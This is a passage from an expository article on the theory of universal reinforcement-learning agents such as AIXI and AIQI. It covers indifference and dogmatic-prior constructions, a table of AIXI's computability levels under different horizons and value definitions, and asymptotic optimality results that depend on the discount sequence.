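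For every program with one key, there are programs of the same length and weight with each of the other keys. With m = 1, action 0 under key 0 has the same effect as action 1 under key 1, and vice versa, so averaged over both keys, the two actions lead to the same percepts with the same probabilities. With a larger m, the agent may learn something about the earlier bits of the key, but the next bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Nothing the agent does in its first m cycles affects the probabilities of its percepts in those cycles, and later percepts don't count toward the value it maximizes, so its behavior depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule.

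The construction needs a finite m because the key is part of the program, and an endless key would leave no room for anything after it. If the designer keeps this computer but gives the agent a lifetime longer than m, actions after step m take effect unscrambled and the agent is no longer indifferent. With a discount sequence, the agent is only nearly indifferent at the start, since the values of any two policies can differ by up to $\Gamma_{m+1}/\Gamma_1$, which is about 0.00003 for γ = 0.9 and m = 100.

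Leike and Hutter concede that such a computer is unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than m bits. With Hutter's proposed lifetime of $2^{2^{16}}$, every program would have to be at least that many bits long.

The *dogmatic prior* works with either kind of horizon. For any computable policy π, it adds to the original mixture an environment that behaves like that mixture while the agent follows π, but sends the agent to hell (reward 0 forever) once it deviates. An agent that follows π sees the same percepts either way, so it never gets evidence against the hell environment, and the relative weights stay fixed. If the hell environment starts with ten times the weight of the original mixture and rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating is always worth at most 1/11. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

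A finite lifetime makes this result stronger. An agent with m cycles can encounter only finitely many histories, so the designer can make the threat strong enough for all of them. For every policy, even an incomputable one, some mixture then makes it the only optimal policy for as long as the agent follows it. With an endless discounted future, the agent may eventually reach a history where the expected future reward from π is so low that deviating is worth the risk. Leike and Hutter therefore prove only that, for any computable π and any chosen margin, some mixture brings AIXI's value at the start within that margin of π's. They do this by making the agent follow π until almost no discount weight remains.

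### Computability

For any single lifetime m, AIXI's policy is a finite table of histories and actions, so some program prints it, even if nobody can tell which one. Leike and Hutter therefore consider programs that take m as input, and prove that none produces the right policy for every m. They also prove that no program computes AIXI with an infinite discounted horizon.

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. A problem is *limit computable* if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even though nobody may know when that has happened. The halting problem is an example. To find out whether a program ever stops, run it and answer "no" until it does. Harder problems require an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. The levels relevant here are:

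- Δ₁: computable.
- Δ₂: limit computable.
- Δ₃: limit computable with an oracle for the halting problem.
- Δ₄: limit computable with an oracle for whether programs that use the previous oracle ever halt.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary program could approximate it and it couldn't guide practical research. Whether AIXI qualifies depends on the horizon and on how its value is defined in environments that may stop producing percepts. The table lists the lowest levels where they could place AIXI.

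| Which rewards count | Horizon | Exactly optimal AIXI | AIXI within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in histories that continue | Infinite, discounted | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| Only those in histories that continue | Finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| All rewards received | Infinite, discounted | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| All rewards received | Finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

The exactly optimal agent is harder to compute because it has to recognize ties. When approximations of two values get closer and closer together, the values may be equal or slightly different. An agent that accepts a loss of ε can ignore such small differences.

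The first two rows use Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon. It takes the expected reward over histories that last at least m cycles and then lets m go to infinity, so a reward doesn't count if the interaction later ends. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The agent takes the 0.01 under this definition, but it takes the 1 under the definition in the last two rows, which adds each reward as it arrives.

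The second definition is also easier to compute. If no reward is negative, the total cannot fall as the calculation includes more cycles, so if a finite calculation exceeds some number, the full total does too. Under the original definition, the result can fall again as m grows, so one would have to check arbitrarily large values of m. A finite lifetime removes the need to take a limit, which improves computability by one level under the original definition but not at all under the second. Computability is therefore a reason to change the definition of value rather than to limit the agent's lifetime.

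These results require only that a program can approximate the discount weights from below, so they cover even the universal discount. AImu is easier to compute. If its environment never ends and the discount is computable, a program can find a policy within ε of optimal by ignoring everything beyond the effective horizon. No program can calculate that horizon for the universal discount.

### Universal agents that keep exploring

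Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within a chosen ε of the optimum in every environment on its list. They assume that the agent's predictors include the true probabilities of its own returns.

This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem about strong asymptotic optimality, which concerns agents that never act at random. AIQI chooses a random action in a small share of cycles forever, so it would eventually play "down" three times in a row and find the hidden reward. The random actions always lose it a little reward, which is one reason it gets only within ε of the optimum.

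Kim and Lee prove the theorem for geometric discounting. They extend it to other discounts only if the ratio $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ eventually stays below some number smaller than 1. Under this condition, the weights shrink at least as fast as some geometric sequence and the effective horizon is bounded.

The proof uses this bound in two places. First, AIQI's fixed prediction horizon H must cover nearly all the discount weight at every age. Second, the agent must have a fixed minimum chance of exploring its way through the next stretch of an optimal policy. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and two actions, the stretch is 39 cycles long. The agent explores in one cycle out of 1,000, so the minimum chance is only about $2 \times 10^{-129}$. That is enough to prove a result about the limit, but the chance would shrink toward zero if the horizon kept growing.

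The condition excludes all discounts with growing horizons. Under the quadratic discount, for instance, the ratio is k/(k + 2), which approaches 1. Hutter's theorem about ergodic environments requires the ratio to approach 1, so no discount sequence satisfies the conditions of both theorems.

Other recent universal agents have the same restriction. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future behavior instead of searching for the best plan. Kim and Lee object that the original proof of its optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They add random exploration and prove that the resulting agent also gets within ε of the optimum, again under geometric discounting. The 2019 agent of Cohen, Catt and Hutter is strongly asymptotically optimal without the ε, but also needs a bounded horizon. None of these guarantees covers the quadratic discount that Hutter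 recommended.
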